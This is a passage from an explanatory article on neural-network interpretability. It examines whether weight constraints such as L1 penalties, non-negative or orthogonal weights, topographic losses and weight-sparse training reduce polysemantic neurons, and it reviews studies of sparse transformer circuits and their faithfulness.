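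Whether the penalty favours shared neurons depends on how the next layer uses them. Suppose a target neuron only has to detect whether the picture contains either a cat or a car. One shared neuron could pass on both signals, or two separate neurons could each pass on one. In the pair code, the next layer must instead recover every feature separately. The table compares the penalties without biases, after the rescaling that minimises each one.

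| Measure | "Cat or car": one shared neuron | "Cat or car": two separate neurons | 5,000 separate outputs: pair code, per feature | 5,000 separate outputs: one neuron per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.83 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2.83 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

A shared neuron for cats and cars needs less weight by three of the four measures if the next layer treats them alike, but separate neurons need less by all four if the next layer has to tell them apart. Unit 4e:55 is in the second case, since InceptionV1 gives cats and cars different labels, so a penalty on total weight does favor separate neurons there. However, a layer with only 1,000 neurons can't give each of 5,000 features its own. It has to share neurons or drop features, and a strong enough penalty will favor dropping features.

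Weight decay may even reduce the number of neurons in use. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* reports that it is equivalent to a type of L1 penalty and leads to solutions in which many neurons have all-zero weights. This follows from the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. When the two weight vectors have equal length, the penalty on the neuron is twice the product of their lengths, so it shrinks in proportion to the neuron's contribution rather than to the contribution's square. As with L1, this can push small contributions to zero, but it removes whole neurons instead of single connections, which leaves fewer neurons for the remaining features.

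L1 penalties also do little about accidental sharing. In the toy model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, the L1 penalty acts directly on the weights. Two features add 2 to the sum of absolute weights whether they share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, or have separate neurons, each with a weight of 1. Reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so the loss doesn't favour separating them.

### Non-negative weights

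Some constraints restrict the sign of the weights instead of their size. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, require

w ≥ 0

for the weights of each neuron. They argue that people understand a complicated structure more easily if it consists of simpler concepts that they can understand separately. They tested the constraint on handwritten digits and Reuters news articles, and report that it made the networks easier to interpret.

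Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, argues that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because some of their terms cancel. For example, a neuron may have a weight of 5 from one whisker detector and −4 from another that is almost identical. Whiskers then have a net effect of about 1, which can't be seen from either weight alone. With non-negative weights, no input can cancel another, so the inputs with large weights are the ones that activate the neuron.

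A related aim is to represent objects as sums of parts. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) tries this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It replaces ordinary weight decay with a term that penalizes negative weights. Unlike a hard limit, a penalty still allows some negative weights. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) notes that some remained and tries to enforce the constraint more strictly.

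The cat-and-car neuron already satisfies the non-negative weight constraint, since both its weights are . Only its bias is negative, and the constraint does not usually cover biases. Non-negative weights would make it easier to see that this neuron responds to "cat or car", but it would still be polysemantic. Superposition would also still be possible, because the pair code uses only positive weights to store and recover the features.

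The constraint also severely limits what a network can compute. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that networks without negative weights cannot approximate every continuous function, however large they are. This holds for any activation function that never decreases, including ReLU, because raising an input to such a network can never lower an output.

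The main example is "exclusive or", which should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the first input is 1 and the second changes from 0 to 1, the output should fall from 1 to 0, but in a network with non-negative weights it can only stay the same or rise. Any such network is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 either before or after the change. In an illustration from the paper, a deer has to avoid leaves that are green and straight or red and curved, while green curved leaves and red straight ones are safe, so neither colour nor shape is enough on its own. Flipping the sign of a single weight in a small network solves the problem.

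Image classifiers use negative weights. In InceptionV1, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, which Olah and colleagues say sharpens the contrast between them. The curve detectors also rely on negative weights. A ban on negative weights would rule out these circuits, which researchers understand fairly well, but still allow a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

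### Orthogonal weights

Superposition stores features in overlapping directions, so an obvious countermeasure is to make the directions perpendicular. Let W_i be the list of weights from input i to every neuron in the layer. The constraint is

W_i · W_j = 0 for every pair of different inputs i and j.

The penalty form of the orthogonality constraint is λ Σ (W_i · W_j)², summed over all pairs. The hard version requires each of these dot products to be zero, which rules out superposition if each input is a single feature. But a layer of m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, so the network must drop any further features.

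Even with enough neurons, the constraint allows polysemantic ones. For example, the two neurons

neuron 1 = ReLU((cat + car)/√2), neuron 2 = ReLU((car − cat)/√2)

have perpendicular weights for "cat" and "car", but neuron 1 responds to both. More generally, if R is a rotation, replacing W with RW leaves every angle unchanged:

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

A constraint that depends only on these angles therefore cannot favour features that line up with neurons.

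The ReLU encourages features to line up with the neurons, but it can undo the orthogonality. In the example, a cat produces activations of 0.71 and 0, and a car produces 0.71 and 0.71. These activation vectors are only 45 degrees apart, although the weight vectors are 90 degrees apart.

Without a ReLU on the hidden layer, something else has to give the neurons' axes a special role. The L1 penalty does this in the toy model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, but an orthogonality constraint does not.

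Orthogonality and non-negative weights *together* exclude the cat-and-car neuron. The product W_cat · W_car is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's weight for "cat" times its weight for "car". If no weight is negative, the sum can be zero only if every term is zero, so no neuron can have nonzero weights for both inputs. But the same argument also rules out a neuron that combines eyes and snouts. Each neuron can have only one input, so the two constraints are at least as strict as a limit of k = 1.

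### Short connections and separate groups

Brains have to fit their connections into a limited space, which has inspired penalties on connection length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) call their version brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position and add a cost that grows with the length of each connection. In its basic form the penalty is

λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|,

where d_ij is the distance between neurons i and j. This is an L1 penalty that charges more for long connections. Liu and colleagues wanted modules that people could see in a drawing of the network, and report finding such modules on many simple tasks.

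The penalty discourages the cat-and-car neuron only if the cat and car detectors are far apart. If they are ten steps apart and the shared neuron sits on a line between them, its two connections have a combined length of at least 10. If they are next to each other, the combined length can be as small as 1. Training determines what each neuron detects, so it can place the two detectors side by side, and the penalty favors this arrangement if a shared neuron is useful.

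Another penalty makes neighbouring neurons alike. Mayukh Deb, Mainak Deb and N. Apurva Ratan Murty introduced it in 2025 as TopoLoss, to give networks something like the maps in the brain, where neighbouring cells do similar things. It arranges the neurons of a layer on a grid and adds

α Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

over all neighbouring pairs, where w_i is neuron i's list of weights. This can actually favour mixed neurons. Take three neurons in a row, and write each one's weights for "cat" and "car" in brackets. The row (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) has a penalty of 0 + 2 = 2. If the middle neuron becomes (0.5, 0.5), the penalty falls to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A mixed neuron makes the border between cats and cars smoother.

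Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested TopoLoss on a small vision transformer with 100 ImageNet classes. They trained three copies for each of three penalty strengths. For each neuron, they measured the entropy H of its activation across the classes, which is highest if the neuron responds equally to all of them. Their score is

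M = (H_max − H) / H_max,

so a neuron that responds to a single class scores 1. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty, a difference no larger than chance would produce.

The penalty did change how groups of neurons worked. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 neurons that responded most to it and copied their activations from a picture of that class into the network's processing of another picture. Without the penalty, this changed the network's score for the class 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons did. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

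Ranka and colleagues describe these groups as clusters on the grid, but they selected the neurons by activation, not by position, and the strongest penalty brought them only about 6% closer together. The score M is also a rough measure of polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds equally to ten of the 100 classes scores 0.5 whether the classes are ten breeds of dog or ten unrelated objects. The result is therefore weak evidence that TopoLoss leaves the number of polysemantic neurons unchanged, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

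Other penalties act on connections between groups. In the simplest form, one assigns every neuron to a group and adds the squared weights between different groups to the loss:

λ Σ w_ij², summed over connections whose ends are in different groups.

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a "clusterability loss" with the same aim of stopping groups from interfering with each other. It argues that a modular layer has to represent a much smaller range of features. This could reduce superposition, but the penalty doesn't sort features by meaning. It doesn't increase when a neuron responds to both cats and cars if both detectors are in that neuron's group. If a network divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes evenly among 12 groups, each group handles about 83 classes, including many unrelated pairs.

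### Can weights show which inputs are related?

All these constraints face the same difficulty, which a cross-modal neuron makes clear. A neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider and to the written word "spider" could have the activation

a = ReLU(photo + word − 0.5).

This neuron has the same weights and bias as the cat-and-car neuron, so any rule based only on these numbers must allow both or forbid both. Distinguishing them by meaning requires information about what the inputs represent, which the weights do not contain. Penalties based on positions or groups can treat the two neurons differently, but positions and groups do not contain that information either.

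The problem also arises outside text. A constraint that stopped neurons from combining separate cases would remove InceptionV1's detector of dog heads facing left or right, along with unit 4e:55.

A more ambitious rule could forbid a neuron from combining inputs whose own incoming weights have little in common. This could separate the earlier examples, since detectors for the two dog poses probably share many inputs, such as fur, while detectors for cats and cars share fewer. But detectors for a spider's legs and for the letters of the word "spider" also have little in common, so the rule would probably forbid most cross-modal neurons. It could also mistakenly allow a neuron that combines eyes and headlights, since both may rely on detectors of circles.

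A penalty on total weight could discourage a neuron that responds to both cats and cars but allow one that responds to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider", without any information about which concepts are related. Training minimises the penalty together with the errors on the data, so the outcome depends on the data as well as the weights. As shown earlier, sharing a neuron between two inputs adds little to the penalty if the next layer uses them in the same way, but much more if it has to tell them apart. In CLIP, a photograph of a spider and the written word can both help to match a picture with a caption about spiders, so using one neuron for both may save connections. An ImageNet classifier has to separate cats from cars, so sharing a neuron between them may increase the penalty.

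This argument depends on the task and on having enough spare neurons. If the labels do not require a distinction between two inputs, the penalty does not favor keeping them apart. For instance, a network that only has to tell living things from vehicles could merge spiders with cats without increasing its loss.

In language models, the vocabulary is another source of meaning, because a neuron's weights can be translated into a score for every word. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) proposes that monosemantic neurons give a few words much higher scores than the rest. Its method measures this with kurtosis, which is high for a list with a few extreme values, and uses it to split mixed neurons from their weights alone. But kurtosis does not measure whether the words are related. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a neuron that scores 1 for one word and 0 for the rest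 has a kurtosis of about 1,000. If it scores 1 for two words, its kurtosis is about 500, whether the words are "spider" and "web" or "cat" and "poetry". Image classifiers have no vocabulary, although their class labels could play a similar role in the last layers.

### Rules that use activations or data

Some proposals constrain what the neurons do instead of their weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an early example, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and coauthors introduced in 2022. It replaces the usual activation function with

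u × softmax(u),

where u is the list of totals that the neurons in a layer have computed. The softmax gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the largest total gets by far the largest share. For totals of 4, 1 and 1, the activations are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. The strongest neuron nearly silences the others, so features tend to settle on single neurons.

SoLU led to more monosemantic neurons, but it did not eliminate superposition. The suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength. Layer normalisation, a later step in the network, rescales activations to a standard size, so it could amplify these features again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that local rules may not remove the incentive for superposition, and treats this as a reason to constrain the weights of the whole network. More fundamentally, SoLU works against codes that spread a feature over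 several neurons, but it does not stop the same neuron from dominating in both a picture of a cat and a picture of a car.

To separate related from unrelated inputs, a rule needs evidence about which inputs belong together. *DUNE* gets this evidence by sorting the inputs that activate a neuron into clusters, one for each apparent concept. It then replaces the neuron with one subunit per concept. An incoming weight that matters clearly more for one concept goes only to that concept's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally. Either way, their weights add up to the original. For the cat-and-car neuron, the connection from "cat" would go to one subunit and the connection from "car" to the other. This repairs an existing neuron but does not prevent it from forming.

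Captions can provide the evidence during training. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network to CLIP that processes both images and texts and outputs only non-negative numbers. Training multiplies an image's outputs g(image) by a text's outputs g(text), neuron by neuron, and adds up the products. It raises this total for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

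This can distinguish the two test neurons because the captions show which inputs belong together. If a neuron fires with strength 1 for both a picture of a cat and a caption about a car, it adds 1 to the total for a mismatched pair. Activations cannot be negative, so no product is negative and other neurons cannot cancel this contribution. The loss uses the exponential of the total, so the mismatched pair counts about 2.7 times as much as it would without the neuron. If a neuron fires for both a picture of a spider and a caption about spiders, it raises the total for a matching pair, which lowers the loss.

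The measured improvement was modest. Yan and colleagues found that a neuron's top images were on average 16% more similar to each other than random images were, compared with 11% in ordinary CLIP. For texts, the figure rose from 45% to 59%. These numbers do not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the comparison did not include an added network that could also output negative numbers. Yan and colleagues also found that most features remained cross-modal, but their definition nearly guarantees this. They counted a feature as cross-modal if its balance between images and text was within one standard deviation of the average, a range that contains about two thirds of the values in any bell-shaped distribution.

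## What happened when language models were trained with sparse weights?

The most thorough test of a simple weight constraint so far used language models, not image classifiers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, then examined how these models carry out simple tasks. The work came from OpenAI and appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. A limit on the number of connections still allows a neuron to have several unrelated meanings, so only an experiment could show whether training would produce such neurons. (Vision researchers have tried a related approach, for example in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a pruned vision transformer.)

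OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea as giving a network many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each. This makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons, because each additional neuron uses up some of the allowed connections.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are similar in design to GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and learn to predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers. For each token, the layers pass along a running total made up of 2,048 numbers, called channels. A neuron takes input from some of these channels and adds its output to others.

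After every training step, the method keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a table may keep two of its four weights and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The next update still applies to all four, so a zeroed weight can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of one of the kept weights.

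The number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Every weight matrix keeps the same fraction of nonzero weights, and the rule also covers biases and the matrix that converts tokens into numbers. The method leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights to reduce the number of neurons that never activate.

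The experiment does not isolate the effect of sparse weights, because Gao and colleagues also limited the activations. At many points in the network, they kept only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. A moderate limit helped, but a strict one did harm. Sparser weights also concentrated the activity of the running total in fewer channels.

Gao and colleagues tried a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights with a smooth function. It gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

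### Smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to compare sparse and dense models. In each task, a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task requires closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another requires keeping track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can still do the job. The parts it can remove, called nodes, are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the running total. Each node has a trainable number that switches it on if positive and off if negative. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The algorithm minimises

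task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on),

where c sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the algorithm borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which is what a model would have if it always gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by the number of its edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

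Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges. In a dense model practically every weight is nonzero, so ten neurons that all read from the same ten channels have 100 edges, however simple the computation is. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with other models and counted nodes instead. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third task only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. Sparse models therefore probably do have smaller circuits, but the difference may be less than sixteenfold.

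### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit that closes strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron activates for both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer carries this information from the opening mark to the end of the string.

An attention head computes a key and a value for every token so far, and a query for the current token. It multiplies the query by each key and uses a softmax to turn the products into shares that add up to 1. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects any quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds.

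Suppose the product of query and key is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of four other tokens. The opening mark then receives a share of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) ≈ 0.97.

If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.97 or −0.97. A positive output makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative output makes a single one more likely.

This circuit's two neurons, key channel and value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers' simplified description of the circuit leaves out other components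 with a further 1,217.

The bracket circuit did allow a test on the full model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. For example, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets among 20 tokens also give only 0.1, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

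### Do the neurons have one meaning?

A neuron that looks simple on one task could do something unrelated elsewhere, so Gao and colleagues checked what activates the nodes of the string circuit across the whole training distribution. Some nodes were exactly monosemantic, but others were not. Their published example is the node through which the attention head writes to the running total. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node for its clarity and say that not all nodes are as clear.

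The problem is worse in circuits for harder tasks, where concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though Gao and colleagues say this happens much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. One is that a little superposition within small groups of nodes is the best solution, in which case removing it would take an even stricter constraint, and even that might not work. The other is that the models are too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where large sparse autoencoders have millions.

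Gao and colleagues do not report what share of neurons is polysemantic in either kind of model, so their evidence comes mostly from looking at examples. Randomly chosen nodes seemed "somewhat interpretable". The rule that every neuron keeps at least four weights may have made this sample look less interpretable by keeping neurons that would otherwise have died.

The best sign that the weight constraint itself matters comes from experiments that varied the limits on both weights and activations. With sparser weights, more neurons could be active at once before features became polysemantic, which suggests that the limit on activations was not the only thing preventing polysemanticity.

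A label may not be enough to explain even a neuron with one meaning, because how active the neuron is can matter as well as when it is active. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel has three levels of activity, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

### What the constraint costs

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for the nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

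The larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so they can't make good use of the chips' fastest units. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip about 60 trillion. Training is even harder to speed up, because the method needs an update for every weight, including the zeros, before it can select which ones to keep.

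*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the same project, calls this a "terrible cost". In return, the constraint guarantees that each neuron interacts with only a few others and rules out interference weights, which connect features only because they overlap. According to the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the method will probably never be used to train the most capable models directly. The main hope is to train a moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people can understand completely.

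### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if researchers could also use it to understand a dense one, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" between them at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

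Training rewards accurate translation of activations between the dense and sparse models. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model. Without the hybrids, the two models could have similar activations at a given layer but use them differently in later layers.

Gao and colleagues then used the sparse model to find changes that would steer a four-layer dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel that encodes the type of mark to its value for a single mark, then sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make a line ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", which needs a colon. The dense model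 became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These two hand-picked examples show that the dense model has directions corresponding to channels in the sparse one, but not that both models compute their answers by the same steps.

Later work suggests caution about comparing the steps. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps of simple logical proofs. They mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, a much looser limit than Gao and colleagues used. When they compared groups of connections, the two models' circuits had little in common, in some cases hardly more than expected by chance.

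The circuits looked much more alike when Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. But many heads had the same score, and Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to choose among them. When they broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply, so a claim that two models share a circuit can depend on how ties are broken.

The same study has a more encouraging result about modules. Some tasks needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. Sheng and Fu identified components that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its parts. Removing them from a sparse model lowered accuracy on combined tasks but left accuracy on single-rule tasks largely intact.

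### Do the circuits match the model?

Drori argues that circuits from sparse models gave the right answers without working the way the full models did. The study used two-layer models trained on simple English stories, the sparsest with 1 weight in 500 nonzero. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a name, to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

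In one test, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one in which the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes. But a search that can find a circuit for a task the model never learned may also produce spurious circuits for real tasks.

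Drori also compared circuits with the models they came from. On the pronoun task, one attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the circuit. The circuit worked only because the values it kept were near zero everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

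The circuits differed most clearly from the full model on new sentences. In the task with two people, the search used only sentences in which one was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches, which had different random starting points, found a circuit that followed the second rule and failed on these sentences.

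One possible cause is cancellation. Suppose one node adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Together they have no effect, but a search that removes the second node finds a "circuit" that raises the score by 3. In a large network, a search can selectively remove nodes from many such pairs until the remaining nodes produce the desired output.

Rescaling can also let a circuit score well with only a small part of the full model's mechanism. Before computing its final scores, the model rescales the running total to a standard size. Suppose many nodes in the full model together add 10 in the direction of the right answer, and the other nodes add 20 in a perpendicular direction. The total has a length of √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4, so after rescaling to length 1 the right answer gets 10/22.4, or 0.45. If a circuit adds only 1 in each direction, the right answer gets 1/√2, or 0.71, which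 is more than in the full model. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on new sentences improved in one sparse model but got worse in another.

Drori points out that these findings are evidence against the search method, not against training with sparse weights. In an important departure from the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average activation, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments, but agreed that the changes in what nodes and attention heads do were a very clear demonstration.

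Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits are not completely faithful. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other inputs, instead of with one fixed average. In their early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass. But the researchers used the bracket circuit to correctly predict errors in the complete model, which would be unlikely if that circuit were only a product of the search. This is good evidence for that one circuit, which they also checked by hand, but not for all the circuits behind the sixteenfold figure.

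Another commenter on Drori's post proposed a way to prevent cancellation. An opponent would choose which discarded nodes to remove and which to restore, to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depends on removing one half of a cancelling pair would break when the opponent restored that half.

The problem can also arise with dense models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular way of explaining these models, in which a second network imitates the original. In a toy example with a known solution, the second network replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

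### Describing single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids searching for circuits by studying each weight separately, on all kinds of input. It covers the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages of text where the language model's predictions changed most. An AI model then read these passages and produced up to 100 short rules, written as Python functions, for when the weight matters. In Gao and colleagues' model, for example, the rule for one weight is that the current token is "import" or "from".

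To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. With L₀ for the loss of the intact model, L₁ for the loss without the weight and L_rule for the loss in this test, they computed

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

They then kept the weight only where the rule does *not* apply and called the result the inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the intact model and 2.010 without the weight. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

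| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the layers of neurons. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other.

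The exact rates are less certain than the models' ranking. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the results on new text. Using a different AI model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking.

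Individual weights also matter more in sparse models, which makes their effects easier to measure. Hardly any weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same order among weights with effects of similar size.

The test shows that a short rule can predict when a weight matters. Its main weakness for polysemantic neurons is that the rule doesn't have to describe one concept. Some rules are just lists of tokens with no obvious connection, such as "th", "ode" and "b". A weight that mattered for the words "cat" and "car" could pass with the rule "the token is *cat* or *car*".

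The test can also miss weights that have one meaning, because its rules use only nearby tokens and cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight from the string circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it.

The weights of a single neuron can follow different rules and still handle related cases. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech. Some of its weights activate it for "said" and "whispered", and others suppress it for "thought" and "believed". InceptionV1's dog-head detector similarly combines two poses.

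### Small circuits without sparse training

Some researchers have tried to get sparse connections without the expensive training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and replace a table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ AB, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together.

Replacing the table W with the product AB inserts a layer of new units between the table's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. The method sets the entries of A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations.

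Yan, Huang and colleagues applied this method to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion weights. For equally accurate replacements, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from other methods, and the fitting used less than 1% as much data. In the largest model, they replaced only one table at a time. They replaced all the attention and neuron tables together only in the smallest version of GPT-2, where they also had to retrain the nonzero entries. The method doesn't prevent polysemantic neurons, because it adds new units without changing what the original neurons respond to.

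*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activations instead of weights, allowing only a few neurons per layer of a language model to be active at once. It reports highly monosemantic neurons and compact circuits, and its main model scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test. It also finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. If that holds in larger models, limiting activations may be a more efficient way to get monosemantic neurons than limiting weights.

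Small circuits may not require a weight constraint. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons in an ordinary dense model were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. The string circuit had only 12 nodes, but the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. The neurons in a small circuit can also still be polysemantic, since each of the 100 could have other meanings in other sentences.

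## Do sparse or modular weights give simpler vision models?

The evidence is less encouraging for vision models than for language models. Most of it comes from pruning, in which researchers train an ordinary network and then set its least useful weights to zero. Pruning takes far less compute than sparse training, but so far it has made weights more modular without making neurons or circuits simpler. Other researchers have rewarded networks for keeping groups of neurons separate, or have built the separation into the architecture.

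### Units in pruned classifiers

In an early test of single units, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) pruned ResNet-50 with the lottery ticket method, which trains a network, removes the smallest weights, returns the others to their values at or near the start of training, and trains again. The paper then counted the units that recognised a concept people could name. Pruning didn't change the count until it removed so many weights that accuracy began to fall. Removing weights the network didn't need for accuracy therefore made it neither more nor less interpretable.

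*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports an apparently opposite result for the smaller ResNet-18, where the share of interpretable neurons in a late layer rose with each round of pruning. But this share was measured after the surviving weights were reset to their starting values and before any retraining, and the concepts were simple ones, such as colours. Choosing which weights to keep can apparently create a few colour detectors in an untrained network, but this result is little evidence about trained networks.

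Both studies counted units that match a concept. A unit that matches "cat" may also respond to cars, so neither count measures how many units were polysemantic.

### A pruned vision transformer

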